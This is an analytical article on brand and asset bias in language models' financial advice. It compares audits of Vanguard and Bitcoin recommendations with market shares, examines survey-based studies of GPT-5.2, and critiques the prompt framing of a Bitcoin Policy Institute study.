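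*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of brand recommendations in five industries, reports much lower index values. It tracked ten brands per industry and measured how often AI answers recommended each one. The index was 0.19 for online business software and 0.23 for consulting, out of a possible 0.90. The study differs from the investment audit in its industries, its models and the set of products used to calculate the index.

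The index for coins also falls sharply when only the ten coins each model named most often are counted, from 0.91 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from 0.82 to 0.14 for Llama. The drop is much smaller for fund managers. GPT-4o's index for its top ten managers is still 0.74 or 0.80, depending on which of the two fund tables is used. The high index for coins is therefore due in large part to the many coins that models named only occasionally, while the index for funds mostly reflects Vanguard's large lead.

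Zhi and colleagues also checked whether the investor's situation changes the index. They calculated it separately for each option, such as each budget, and took the standard deviation of the results. This never exceeded 0.04 for budget, term, risk tolerance or market conditions. For category, it was 0.06 for funds and 0.10 for coins.

The researchers conclude that the first four details have little effect on product bias. That holds for how concentrated the recommendations are, but a model that put everything into USDC during a crisis and everything into Bitcoin during an expansion would have the same index in both cases. Listing the top products under each market condition would have tested product bias more directly.

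The seven models' product lists overlap only partly. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the most similar pair scores 0.48 for funds and 0.38 for coins. Zhi and colleagues take this to mean that models tend to recommend different products.

That conclusion fits the rare names much better than the common ones. This kind of measure counts each name once, whether a model gave it once or 10,000 times. Differences in list length also limit how high the overlap can be. Gemini named 12 fund managers and Claude 100, so even if all 12 were on Claude's list, the overlap would be 0.12, assuming it is calculated the usual way, as shared names divided by all the names either model gave. For coins, the lists range from 69 names for Qwen-Plus to 305 for Gemini.

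The models' lists are much more alike near the top than further down, where many of the names differ. Bitcoin, Ether, SOL, BNB and USDT are among the ten coins that receive the most money in every model.

### Other countries and newer models

Nearly every detail of the audit is American. The researchers set the budgets around 32,000 US dollars, a figure they took from a report on US household wealth. Nearly all the leading fund managers are American. A user in Germany often couldn't act on the same answer, because European brokers generally don't sell US mutual funds to ordinary customers.

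Other researchers have varied the user's country, with mixed results. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, collected portfolio recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles that differed in home country, among other things. They found that the models could generally produce suitable advice that reflected important investor characteristics. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* put one portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each time in the local language. The explanations mentioned local conditions, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries and depended instead on which model the household asked.

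If brand names follow the same pattern, the models could name Vanguard in places where people cannot easily buy its funds. Neither study measured how often the models named each fund manager, so this is a guess.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the audit on newer models. The closest recent evidence on funds comes from Choukhmane and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.2 questions written by ordinary people and let it answer freely. Vanguard products appeared in 7% of the answers, BlackRock's iShares products in 3.4%, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin or Ether in 1.9%. These are shares of all answers, most of which may have named no fund, so they cannot be used to tell whether Vanguard's lead over its rivals has shrunk since 2024.

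For coins, *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) had several models rank eight money-like instruments, including Bitcoin, in eight financial situations. The rankings can show whether models rank Bitcoin above the alternatives in a given situation, but the models had no budget to allocate, so the results cannot be compared with the shares of money the 2024 models allocated.

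## Whether a large share for Vanguard or Bitcoin is a bias

In the audit, GPT-4o put 59% of its fund money into Vanguard, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet put 35% of its coin money into Bitcoin. Both shares are higher than an equal split between products would give. Based on the real market, however, Vanguard's share is about twice as high as one would expect, while Bitcoin's is lower than expected.

### Three yardsticks

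Zhi and colleagues use the standard built into the Gini index, equal exposure, which means that every product should get the same number of recommendations. This standard makes sense if the products are equally good for the user, but investments rarely are.

Fund assets are distributed very unequally among managers. *How Vanguard Compares to the Largest 150 US Fund Families*, an overview by the fund-rating company Morningstar, gives the assets of the ten largest. If the other 140 were all the same size, the Gini index for the 150 would be about 0.73. Their sizes differ, so the true figure must be higher. A model that recommended managers in exact proportion to their assets would therefore look heavily biased. The audit's average of 0.91 for fund managers is less alarming compared with the market's index than with zero, which would mean equal shares.

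A second standard is market share, under which a model should recommend products in proportion to the money people already have in them. Zhi and colleagues come close to this in their discussion, where they ask for recommendations that "more accurately reflect the overall market landscape". Using this standard means assuming that investors as a group have chosen sensibly.

There is a decent argument for recommending coins in proportion to their total value. Somebody who holds every coin in that proportion owns a small slice of the whole market, as an index fund does with stocks. The argument is weaker for fund managers, since nobody needs a slice of every manager's funds. Recommending funds by market share also favours established companies, because a cheap new fund with no assets would never get a recommendation.

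The third yardstick is suitability, or how well a recommendation serves the particular investor, given costs, diversification, time horizon and tolerance for losses. Regulators hold human advisers to versions of this standard, and de Silva seems to have been applying something like it when he called Vanguard and Fidelity index funds reasonable recommendations, as Blumberg reports. Judging suitability requires somebody who can say what a good answer is. When several answers are equally good, as they often are, suitability doesn't determine which company's fund the model should name.

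### The audit's shares against the market's

Vanguard's share of the US fund market has barely changed since the audit. Morningstar's *Fund Family Digest* (2025) reports a share of 28% in August 2025, about one percentage point lower than a year earlier, so in early 2025 it was between 28% and 29%. In June 2026, Vanguard had $11 trillion in assets. According to Morningstar, Vanguard, BlackRock and Fidelity together held about 52% of the assets of the 150 largest managers, which works out to about 28.5% for Vanguard alone.

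These figures include ETFs, whereas the chatbots in the audit were asked for mutual funds. Excluding ETFs barely changes Vanguard's share. *Vanguard Nears BlackRock for Top Spot in U.S. ETF Assets* (Basar, 2026) puts it at 28.7% of the ETF market, and subtracting ETFs from the totals leaves Vanguard with about 28% of the rest.

Bitcoin made up 59.1% of the value of all cryptocurrencies at the end of March 2025, and Ether made up 7.9%, according to CoinGecko's *2025 Q1 Crypto Industry Report* (2025). The quarterly changes in that report imply shares of 54.5% and 11.8% at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Share Falls One Percentage Point as Altcoin Gauge Reaches 48* (2026) put Bitcoin at 59.3% on 17 November 2026 and coins other than Bitcoin and Ether at 30.6%, which leaves about 10% for Ether.

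The table shows the share of the investment amount that each model gave a product, divided by that product's market share. A value of 1 means the model matched the market, and 2 means it gave the product twice its market share.

| Model | Vanguard | Bitcoin, start of 2025 | Bitcoin, November 2026 | Ether, start of 2025 | Ether, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
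| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The Vanguard column uses the audit's table labelled as investment amounts. If the labels on the two fund tables are swapped, the ratios range from 1.4 to 3.3, and Llama's share for Vanguard also exceeds Vanguard's market share.

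#### Fund managers other than Vanguard

Relative to each manager's size, the models favour T. Rowe Price more than Vanguard. T. Rowe Price has about 2% of US fund assets, yet six of the seven models gave it between 12% and 23% of the money. Part of the gap arises because the 2% figure counts ETFs, and T. Rowe Price sells mostly ordinary mutual funds. But even if all its $802 billion were in mutual funds, it would have only about 3.5% of that market. Whichever way the audit's tables are labelled, the same six models gave it at least 9%.

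Capital Group, by contrast, is nearly four times the size of T. Rowe Price and has about 8% of the market, but no model gave it more than 6%. Morningstar describes it as popular with financial advisers and their clients. People who buy through an adviser may write less online about which fund to pick, which would leave models less text to learn from, though nobody seems to have checked this.

Smaller managers were the most underrepresented relative to their market share. Managers outside the ten largest hold roughly a quarter of US fund assets, but in the audit, all the managers outside a model's own top ten together received at most 1.2% of the money.

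#### Bitcoin below its weight, Ether above

A Bitcoin share near 35% is well below the coin's market weight, while Ether's share is above its market weight in every model except Llama. The choice of date hardly changes this. Perly Charts' *Dominance chart*, built on CoinGecko data, shows Bitcoin between 57.0% and 60.7% over the year to late October 2026 and Ether between 9.0% and 13.1%. Even at Ether's high point, the six models would have given it more than its weight. With Ether's March 2025 weight, the ratio of its recommended share to its market weight rises above 3 for Claude and GPT-4o.

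Gemini's allocation to Bitcoin also doesn't match Bitcoin's market share when stablecoins are excluded. Bitcoin made up about 64% of the remaining market in March 2025 but received about 33% of the money Gemini put into coins other than stablecoins.

Bitcoin's low ratios probably reflect the requests more than the models, so they do not show a bias against Bitcoin. Because of the audit's coin categories, a model that put everything into Bitcoin whenever Bitcoin fitted the request, and nothing otherwise, would give it only 36%, close to what GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude gave it.

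Market share also depends on whose holdings are counted. Bybit (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that Bitcoin made up about a third of its customers' portfolios, and that Bitcoin and Ether together made up 58.8% of their holdings excluding stablecoins in May 2025. Claude's 35% for Bitcoin and 62% for the two coins together are close to those figures. But the figures cover only one exchange's customers, and long-term holders often keep their coins elsewhere.

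### The case for naming Vanguard

The main argument for Vanguard is its low fees. Morningstar puts the asset-weighted average annual fee at just under 0.60% for actively managed funds and about 0.10% for index funds. Vanguard's S&P 500 ETF charges 0.03%, according to Traders Union's *BlackRock loses ETF lead as Vanguard fund inflows accelerate* (2026).

On 10,000 dollars, those rates come to almost 60 dollars, 10 dollars and 3 dollars a year. Assuming, for illustration, that the investments earn 6% a year before fees, 10,000 dollars becomes about 56,900 dollars after 30 years at 0.03% and about 47,900 dollars at 0.60%. The fee hardly matters for the audit's imagined investors who need their money within a year, and they could easily lose far more than 60 dollars in a stock fund.

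Vanguard charges low fees on most of its funds. Morningstar ranks it seventh of 150 managers on fees relative to comparable funds, and 91% of Vanguard's assets are in funds with Morningstar's top rating, Gold, though the ratings also take fees into account. About 88% of its assets are in index funds, which spread an investor's money over many securities.

Vanguard is also unusual in being owned by its funds, which are owned by their investors, so no outside shareholders expect a profit from the fees. Morningstar's *Vanguard Continues to Dominate the Fund Industry*, an older article, credits this structure and the low-cost approach for much of the company's success. Vanguard made its largest round of fee cuts, worth an estimated $350 million, in early 2025 and cut more fees at the start of 2026.

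This supports recommending a broad Vanguard index fund to a long-term investor, but not everything the audit counted as Vanguard, since the company also runs 106 actively managed funds. It also doesn't explain why the models favor T. Rowe Price, which sells mainly active funds. If those funds' fees are close to the average for active funds, that preference could cost users more than the preference for Vanguard.

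### When only the competitors lose

Vanguard's low fees are a reason to choose its funds over expensive ones, but a poor reason to choose them over other cheap funds that track the same index. Six of the 150 managers rank ahead of Vanguard on fees. Fidelity, Schwab and BlackRock all sell cheap S&P 500 funds, and Basar reports that Morningstar sees "significant overlap" between Vanguard's and BlackRock's ETFs.

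BlackRock's average fee is higher than Vanguard's, at 0.16% according to Financial Planning's *Vanguard ends BlackRock's 20-year run atop U.S. ETF market*. But BlackRock offers more than 480 US-listed ETFs, many of them specialised, so the average is a poor guide to what its S&P 500 fund charges.

If a chatbot always names Vanguard's version, the user loses practically nothing, but other managers lose customers for reasons unrelated to price or quality. A study that measured only whether users got suitable advice would miss this harm to competitors.

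How much a large share matters depends on its later effects. A rival that loses $1 billion from a fund charging 0.03% a year loses only $300,000 in annual fees, but it may also lose the chance to sell those customers other products later. Zhi and colleagues worry about, but did not test for, a feedback loop in which recommendations make a company bigger, its size brings more coverage, and the coverage leads to more recommendations.

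Size can also help investors for a while. Larger managers can spread their costs over more assets and keep fees low, as Morningstar points out in Basar's article. Eventually, though, too few rivals may remain to keep fees down. Vanguard's ownership structure makes a sudden rise in its fees less likely, but the same can't be assumed of every company a chatbot might favour.

Zhi and colleagues' other worry, that biased recommendations could inflate prices and feed a bubble, makes more sense for single stocks and coins than for a preference for Vanguard. Money that goes into Vanguard's S&P 500 fund instead of Fidelity's buys nearly the same shares.

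### Why coins are different

Two S&P 500 funds from different managers rise and fall together, whereas two coins can have very different results. In the first three months of 2025, Bitcoin fell 11.8% and Ether fell 45.3%, while XRP rose 0.5%, according to CoinGecko. Somebody who put $10,000 into Ether at the start of January on a chatbot's advice would have had about $5,500 at the end of March, compared with about $8,800 in Bitcoin. A model's preference for one coin over another therefore directly affects the investor.

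Among cryptocurrencies, the closest equivalent to a pair of index funds is a pair of dollar stablecoins. USDT was larger than USDC in March 2025, at $143.9 billion against $60.1 billion, yet Gemini named USDC more than four times as often. Because both coins aim for the same price, this looks more like provider bias than anything in the models' treatment of Bitcoin does, although some users may have good reasons to trust one issuer's reserves more than the other's.

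For a cautious saver, which coin to buy may matter less than whether to buy one at all. CoinGecko's *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* puts Bitcoin's volatility at 36.9% a year in that quarter, against 13.7% for the S&P 500. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average. If returns followed a bell curve around an average of zero, a volatility of 37% would mean a loss of roughly a third or more in about one year out of six. The quarter was a calm one for Bitcoin, whose volatility had been 58.4% in the previous quarter.

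Spreading money over many coins in proportion to their market value gives little protection, because Bitcoin makes up most of the total and the others tend to fall with it. At the end of June 2026, the whole crypto market was worth about 52% less than at its peak in October 2025. A saver who bought such a basket at the peak and sold nine months later would have lost around half the money, even though the advice matched the market exactly.

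With different timing, a buyer could have made money. Bitcoin gained 42.7% in the third quarter of 2026, when the S&P 500 gained 2.03%, according to Kitco's *Crypto SWOT* (2026). But a risk-averse person investing for less than a year can't count on buying in the right quarter, and a savings account would usually suit them better than any volatile coin. A stablecoin avoids the price swings if it works as intended, but it normally pays no interest and lacks a bank account's deposit insurance.

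The audit has the requests needed to test this, since 330 of the 4,950 coin requests in its design describe a risk-averse user investing for less than one year. A model that suited its recommendations to each user would put far more into stablecoins for these users than for the rest, but the published tables don't separate the two groups.

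## What models recommend when ordinary people write the questions

When people write their own questions, most answers name no fund. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report Vanguard products in only 7% of GPT-5.2's answers. Vanguard was still the fund company the model named most often, as it was in Zhi and colleagues' audit, which required models to name a fund. The two studies differ mainly in how often the model had to name one.

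### How the researchers collected the questions

Choukhmane and colleagues recruited 1,000 US adults through the online survey platform Prolific. They dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-written responses and 15 whose texts missed the assigned topics, which left 952. Each person wrote a description of their finances, a question about how much to spend over the coming year, and a question about how to invest their savings "between stocks and safer options". The three texts totaled 97 words on average. The instruction for the last question was about types of investment and didn't mention cryptocurrency, so it probably reduced the number of brands and coins in the models' answers.

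The questions are often simple. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey quotes one from someone asking where to invest $50 and then $25 a month.

The researchers used these texts in a simulation of 1,000 lives, starting at age 22 and ending by 90. For each year of each life, they drew the texts of a survey participant with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the participant's personal figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 then had to answer in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the advice into amounts of money, which determined the simulated person's savings for the following year.

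One participant, aged 25 with about $80,000 saved, worried that falling interest rates had made safe accounts less attractive. The simulation gave this question to a 26-year-old with $24,380. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, cheap index funds covering US and international stocks, and government bonds for goals a few years away, but did not name a fund company.

The 7% therefore comes from answers to partly fictional people, who are richer than the survey participants because they follow the advice for decades. Those with jobs hold about $700,000 on average over their working lives, whereas Blumberg reports that around 40% of the participants had less than $10,000. The prompts to GPT-5.2 included these larger sums only when the original text had mentioned savings. If the model names products more often to people with money to invest, 7% is too high for the people who wrote the questions.

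### What the answers named

The March 2026 version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues gives a figure for every provider. The last column below shows each fund provider's figure divided by the total for all fund providers, 13.1%.

| Products | Participants who named them | Answers that named them | Share of fund-provider mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.4% | 6% | 46% |
| iShares (BlackRock) | 0% | 2.9% | 22% |
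| Schwab | 0.1% | 1.3% | 10% |
| SPDR/State Street | 0.3% | 1.1% | 8% |
| Fidelity | 0% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Invesco | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Other funds | 0% | 0.2% | 2% |
| JPMorgan | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cryptocurrency tokens | 1.5% | 2.0% | not a fund |

The August figures differ only slightly from the March ones, and Vanguard appears about twice as often as iShares in both versions. Between versions, the researchers rewrote the instructions for converting advice into money, which changes the savings mentioned in later questions and may explain the small differences. They also changed their description of how often the advice recommends branded products from "routinely" to "sometimes".

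Nearly all of GPT-5.2's mentions of Vanguard were unprompted, since only 0.4% of participants had named a Vanguard product. By contrast, if the model repeated every coin that participants named, about three-quarters of its coin mentions were of coins already in the question.

The researchers searched the answers for keywords, which cannot distinguish a recommendation from a warning. In the March version, 10% of answers mention cryptocurrency, but advice to keep it below 5% of savings would count the same as advice to buy it. The amounts allocated in the simulation are more informative, with individual stocks, cryptocurrency, gold, other commodities and collectibles together receiving only about 1% of the money.

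GPT-5.2 named types of product much more often than brands. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of answers and US government debt in 40%, according to the August version, though only 3.5% and 1% of participants, respectively, had mentioned them.

Blumberg writes that the models "often" recommended specific products that users had not requested, such as Vanguard or Fidelity index funds. "Often" overstates the case for Fidelity, whose funds appear in fewer than 1% of answers. De Silva considers such recommendations reasonable, which is easy to defend for a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. But the researchers' keywords for Vanguard also include its technology and real-estate funds, and the published total doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 named those instead.

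Even at 7%, being named could be worth a lot to a company. Choukhmane told Vereckey that AI advice might be changing how people find and compare financial products. If so, winning customers may depend less on advertising or search rankings and more on how a model describes a fund.

### Reconciling 6% with forced naming

The share of answers that name Vanguard is the product of two other shares:

share naming Vanguard = share naming any fund × share of those that include Vanguard

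When models are forced to name a product, the first factor is close to 1, apart from refusals, so Zhi and colleagues' figures mostly reflect the second factor. In the survey-based study, the first factor is small.

The published figures don't show exactly how often answers name a fund, or how often those answers include Vanguard, because one answer can name several providers. An answer that offers VOO, IVV and SPY as equivalent S&P 500 funds counts once each for Vanguard, iShares and State Street. If no answer named more than one provider, 13.1% of answers would name a fund, and 46% of those would include Vanguard. If every answer that named a fund included a Vanguard one, only 6% of answers would name a fund. The true values lie between these extremes, so at least 87% of answers name none of the funds the researchers counted, and at least 46% of the rest include Vanguard.

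Vanguard received 46% of provider mentions, which is similar to several results from the audit. As the audit's tables are labelled, Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave Vanguard 44% of its fund mentions and DeepSeek-V3 gave it 53%. If the labels are swapped, the nearest models are Qwen-Plus at 43% and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 48%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, is higher in both cases, at 70% as labelled and 59% if swapped. The 46% is about 1.6 times Vanguard's share of the US fund market, so the preference persists when people ask in their own words.

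The two studies count providers differently, however. Choukhmane and colleagues count a provider once per answer, however many of its funds appear. Zhi and colleagues apparently counted each fund, so a plan with four Vanguard funds and one Fidelity fund would give Vanguard 80% of the mentions, compared with 50% under the first method. This difference could explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

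Another problem is the keyword list, which contains 57 fund tickers, including 20 from Vanguard, 11 from iShares and 7 from Fidelity. None are from T. Rowe Price, which received a large share of the money from six of the seven models in the audit, so T. Rowe Price's absence from the table doesn't show that newer models have stopped recommending it. If GPT-5.2 did name funds missing from the list, Vanguard's true share is below 46%.

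The count also leaves out mentions of companies as brokers. GPT-5.2's answer to the 23-year-old who wanted "slow gain" names Fidelity, Vanguard and Schwab only as places to open an account, so it adds nothing to any company's figure. But someone who opens an account at Fidelity will find Fidelity's funds the easiest to buy.

GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the audit, but it also had looser questions and only 200 words to cover both spending and investing. Any of these differences could have reduced the number of brand names, so the low figure doesn't establish progress since 2024. Sending Zhi and colleagues' requests to GPT-5.2, or the survey questions to GPT-4o, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the question. Choukhmane and colleagues reran their simulation on Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, and both gave similar advice on saving and on how much to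 hold in stocks, but the published product figures are for GPT-5.2 only.

An average of 7% could also arise because a few kinds of question almost always produce a Vanguard fund, or because every question has a small chance of producing one. The simulation used each person's texts dozens of times on average, so the researchers' data could show which is closer to the truth, but they report only the average. They did measure variation in the recommended share of stocks, which had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points when they sent the same texts five times.

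### Portfolios full of American shares

An earlier study shows that the choice between two funds from one company can matter more than the choice of company. In *Biased echoes*, published in June 2025, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000 for imagined investors who were 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. They put each request to each model ten times, for a total of 270 requests in the main design. They wrote the prompts themselves and demanded a table of names, ticker symbols and amounts, so this too was forced naming. The first answers date from around mid-2023, so the models are older than most of those in Zhi and colleagues' audit.

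About 93% of the share investments the models recommended were in US companies, compared with 59% in a global fund that weights shares by market value, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025). The models also favoured technology and consumer companies, and shares that had recently seen heavy trading. They recommended more stock picking and more actively managed funds than the global fund contains, at higher cost.

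The benchmark is a Vanguard product, the Total World Stock ETF, so a model that told everyone to invest only in it would match the benchmark perfectly and have the strongest possible provider bias. A model could also name only Vanguard funds and still reproduce the American tilt. For example, a portfolio with 83% in Vanguard's S&P 500 fund and 17% in its world fund would hold 93% US shares.

Whether 93% is too much depends on the investor. The requests gave an amount in dollars but no country, so treating the investor as American would have been reasonable, and many Americans prefer to hold mostly American shares. The same portfolio is harder to justify for someone in Germany with savings in euros.

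Winder and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the requests. The University of St.Gallen reports that telling the model the investor did not want to pay management fees had only a limited effect. Asking the model to avoid common investing mistakes helped more but did not remove the risks.

GPT-5.2's advice to the survey participants looks much better on stock picking, since it put nearly all the stock money into diversified funds. Newer training may be responsible. The older models may also have favored individual companies because they were asked for a table of names and tickers, and a single world fund would fill only one row. The tilt toward American stocks may well remain. In the March version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues, 85% of answers mention stocks and only 12% mention international stocks specifically.

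### The same client, three models

Which chatbot a person uses can also change how much risk it recommends. For *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a preprint posted in May, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each received the same 1,000 invented clients. The models had to choose one of three portfolios for each client:

- conservative, with 30% in stocks and 70% in bonds
- balanced, with 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds
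- aggressive, with 90% in stocks and 10% in bonds

All three models chose the same portfolio for 75.3% of the clients. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agreed for 91.8% of clients, GPT-5.5 and Claude for 78.5%, and Gemini and Claude for 80.3%. These figures imply that exactly two models agreed for each of the remaining 247 clients. Claude differed from the other two for 165 of them, GPT-5.5 for 50 and Gemini for 32.

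Claude recommended the balanced portfolio to 46.8% of clients and the conservative one to 31.5%. The other two models recommended the conservative portfolio to about half of clients and the balanced one to about a third. A client investing $100,000 would hold $30,000 more in stocks with the balanced portfolio than with the conservative one. This difference affects the client far more than whether the stock fund comes from Vanguard or Fidelity.

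Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because each model was tested on each client only once, at settings that allow random variation. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why Claude chose the middle option so much more often. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* similarly found that the advice depended more on the model than on the household's country. The portfolios didn't name any funds, though, so the preprint contains no evidence about product or provider bias in these newer models.

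### What a single question leaves out

In all of these studies, the model answers a single request, with no follow-up. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and asked for three separate texts partly to make up for it. A real user who is told to buy "a total-market index fund" may well ask which one. That question, though written by a user rather than a researcher, is close to forced naming.

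Follow-up questions could greatly increase the share of users who see a Vanguard product. Suppose Vanguard appears in 7% of first answers, 40% of the users who didn't see it then ask for a specific fund, and Vanguard appears in 46% of the replies. About 24% of all users would then see a Vanguard product at some point in the conversation. The 40% is invented, and no published study seems to have measured the real share.

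A longer conversation could also reduce the preference for Vanguard. The chatbot might ask where the user has an account, or remember from an earlier chat, and recommend that company's fund. Workplace retirement plans often offer only a short list of funds, which a user could paste into the chat.

The simulations also don't show how many people would buy what the model recommends. Choukhmane and colleagues calculate only what happens to people who follow the advice every year. They cite early evidence that customers of one AI-powered investment adviser act on its recommendations. But those customers had signed up for an investment service, and someone who asks a general chatbot about $50 may do nothing with the answer.

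## How the wording of the question changes the preference for Bitcoin

Choukhmane and colleagues found cryptocurrencies in 1.9% of GPT-5.2's answers to ordinary people's questions. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, the same model played an independent software agent choosing money for itself and picked Bitcoin in 18.3% of its answers. None of the other 35 models in the study picked Bitcoin less often.

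These results are compatible because the questions differ in whose money it is, what the money is for, and whether the model must choose just one asset.

### What models choose when they play an agent

The institute, an American nonprofit that advocates for Bitcoin, announced the study in March 2026 in *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat*. It calls itself nonpartisan, but it concluded from its results that "AI agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure", and one of the four authors, David Zell, used to lead advocacy work at the company BTC Inc. Because the institute has an interest in the outcome, its method is worth checking closely, and it has published enough of its prompts for readers to do so.

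In the study, 36 models from six companies each answered 28 questions about money nine times, for a total of 9,072 answers. Seven questions covered each of four uses of money: saving, setting prices, making payments, and settlement (the final completion of a transfer). The questions didn't list options or mention Bitcoin. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of all answers, stablecoins in 33.2%, and fiat (state-issued currency and ordinary bank money) in 8.9%.

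In a third-quarter follow-up, the Bitcoin Policy Institute put the same questions to 13 newer models from nine laboratories and collected 3,276 answers.

| Use of money | Bitcoin, first round | Stablecoins, first round | Fiat, first round | Most common choice, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | Bitcoin, 70.8% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% | Fiat, 46.9% |
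| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% | Stablecoins, 73.5% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% | Stablecoins, 46.9% |

Bitcoin was the most common savings choice for each of the 13 newer models, with shares from 40% to 86%. For setting prices, however, fiat's share tripled and overtook Bitcoin's. The questions and the system prompt stayed the same, so the cause must lie mainly in the models or in their sampling settings, which also changed. The older and newer models also come from different mixes of laboratories, so the figures are hard to read as a trend over time.

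In the first round, the Bitcoin Policy Institute reported that smarter models chose Bitcoin more often, citing a rise among Anthropic's models from 41.3% of answers for Claude 3 Haiku to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 76.6% of answers, and the models in the follow-up chose it for savings less often than the older group had.

The institute's claim that models rejected fiat depends on how one counts stablecoins. Someone who picks a stablecoin such as USDC still wants to hold something worth a dollar. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* notes that the data look very different if stablecoins count as an extension of traditional finance. Stablecoins and fiat together make up 76.6% of GPT-5.2's answers. Across all 36 models, they make up 42%, compared with 48% for Bitcoin, and for payments they make up 58%, compared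 with 36% for Bitcoin.

The researchers also counted gold, shares and bonds as digital money, reasoning that a software agent can't hold a physical object. Only 1.1% of answers fell into this group, so this choice hardly affects the totals.

### How the prompt leans toward Bitcoin

According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, every model received a system prompt that described it as an autonomous agent managing its own resources, with "no inherent loyalty" to any currency or financial institution. The researchers told the models to judge each kind of money by its reliability, speed, cost-efficiency, censorship resistance, programmability, counterparty risk (the danger that whoever owes the money fails to pay), volatility and long-term value. They also told the models not to include disclaimers about being an AI.

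Some of these criteria are neutral, and volatility counts against Bitcoin. But censorship resistance, meaning that nobody can block a payment or freeze the funds, is one of Bitcoin's standard selling points, and a bank account does badly on it by design. The list leaves out advantages of bank accounts and government bonds, such as deposit insurance, interest, legal recourse after fraud, and acceptance by landlords and tax offices.

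Byron Gilliam calls these words "crypto-coded" in *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency news company Blockworks. He argues that people have spent a decade filling the internet with explanations of how cryptocurrency provides censorship resistance and programmability, so it's no surprise that a model answers with cryptocurrency when a question uses those words.

Three of the seven savings questions explicitly ask for independence. In one, the agent wants to rely as little as possible on any single third party, institution or platform. In another, its savings must last 10 to 20 years without depending on any one institution surviving. In the third, the agent works in several countries and wants savings that aren't tied to any one country's monetary policy or banking system.

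Those three questions can't account for the whole 79.1%. Each savings question received 324 answers in the first round. Even if all 972 answers to the three had been Bitcoin, 822 of the 1,296 answers to the other four (63%) would also have had to be Bitcoin to reach the published total. The same calculation gives 49% for the follow-up. However, the other four questions came with the same system prompt, and two of them are about protecting purchasing power over several years, which is also a common argument for Bitcoin.

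The savings questions give amounts in unnamed "units" and mention no bills in any particular currency. This removes the main reason most people hold dollars. A saver in Ohio who needs a house deposit in three years will have to pay it in dollars, so if they save in Bitcoin, a fall in its price could leave them unable to buy the house. Holding dollars gives the imagined agent in the questions no such protection.

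The models also had to choose one main asset. If an answer split the money, the researchers counted only the largest part, so a plan with 40% in Bitcoin and 30% each in gold and dollars would have counted as Bitcoin. The 79.1% is therefore a share of first choices and can't be compared with the figures in Zhi and colleagues' audit, which are shares of the amount invested.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledges that the framing of its system prompt may have influenced the results, and it plans to test alternatives. The follow-up reused the original prompt, so it did not test any. The institute also says that models' preferences do not predict real-world adoption and that its results indicate patterns in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with its forecast that agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure.

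In its press release, the Bitcoin Policy Institute describes the models' choices as "revealed preferences", an economists' term for preferences inferred from what people actually choose. Gilliam objects in Blockworks that the models only stated what they would do. An agent with real money would have to deal with identity checks, fraud, custody risks and keeping its passwords safe, and might make more practical choices. In the follow-up, the institute notes that it did not observe agents spending or saving real money.

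### How much 9,072 answers can show

The number of answers makes the study look more precise than it is. Each model answered each question at three temperatures (which control how random the output is) and with three random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes answers at temperature 0 as "fully deterministic". If so, the seed has no effect at that temperature, and 2,016 of the 3,024 answers are duplicates.

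Answers can vary at the higher temperatures, but nine answers from one model to one question will still tend to agree. A standard correction converts them into an effective sample size:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of repeats per question and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With 9,072 answers, nine repeats and an invented correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 1,230. If the repeats always agreed, it would be 1,008, one for each combination of a model and a question. For generalising to other savings questions, the sample size is only seven.

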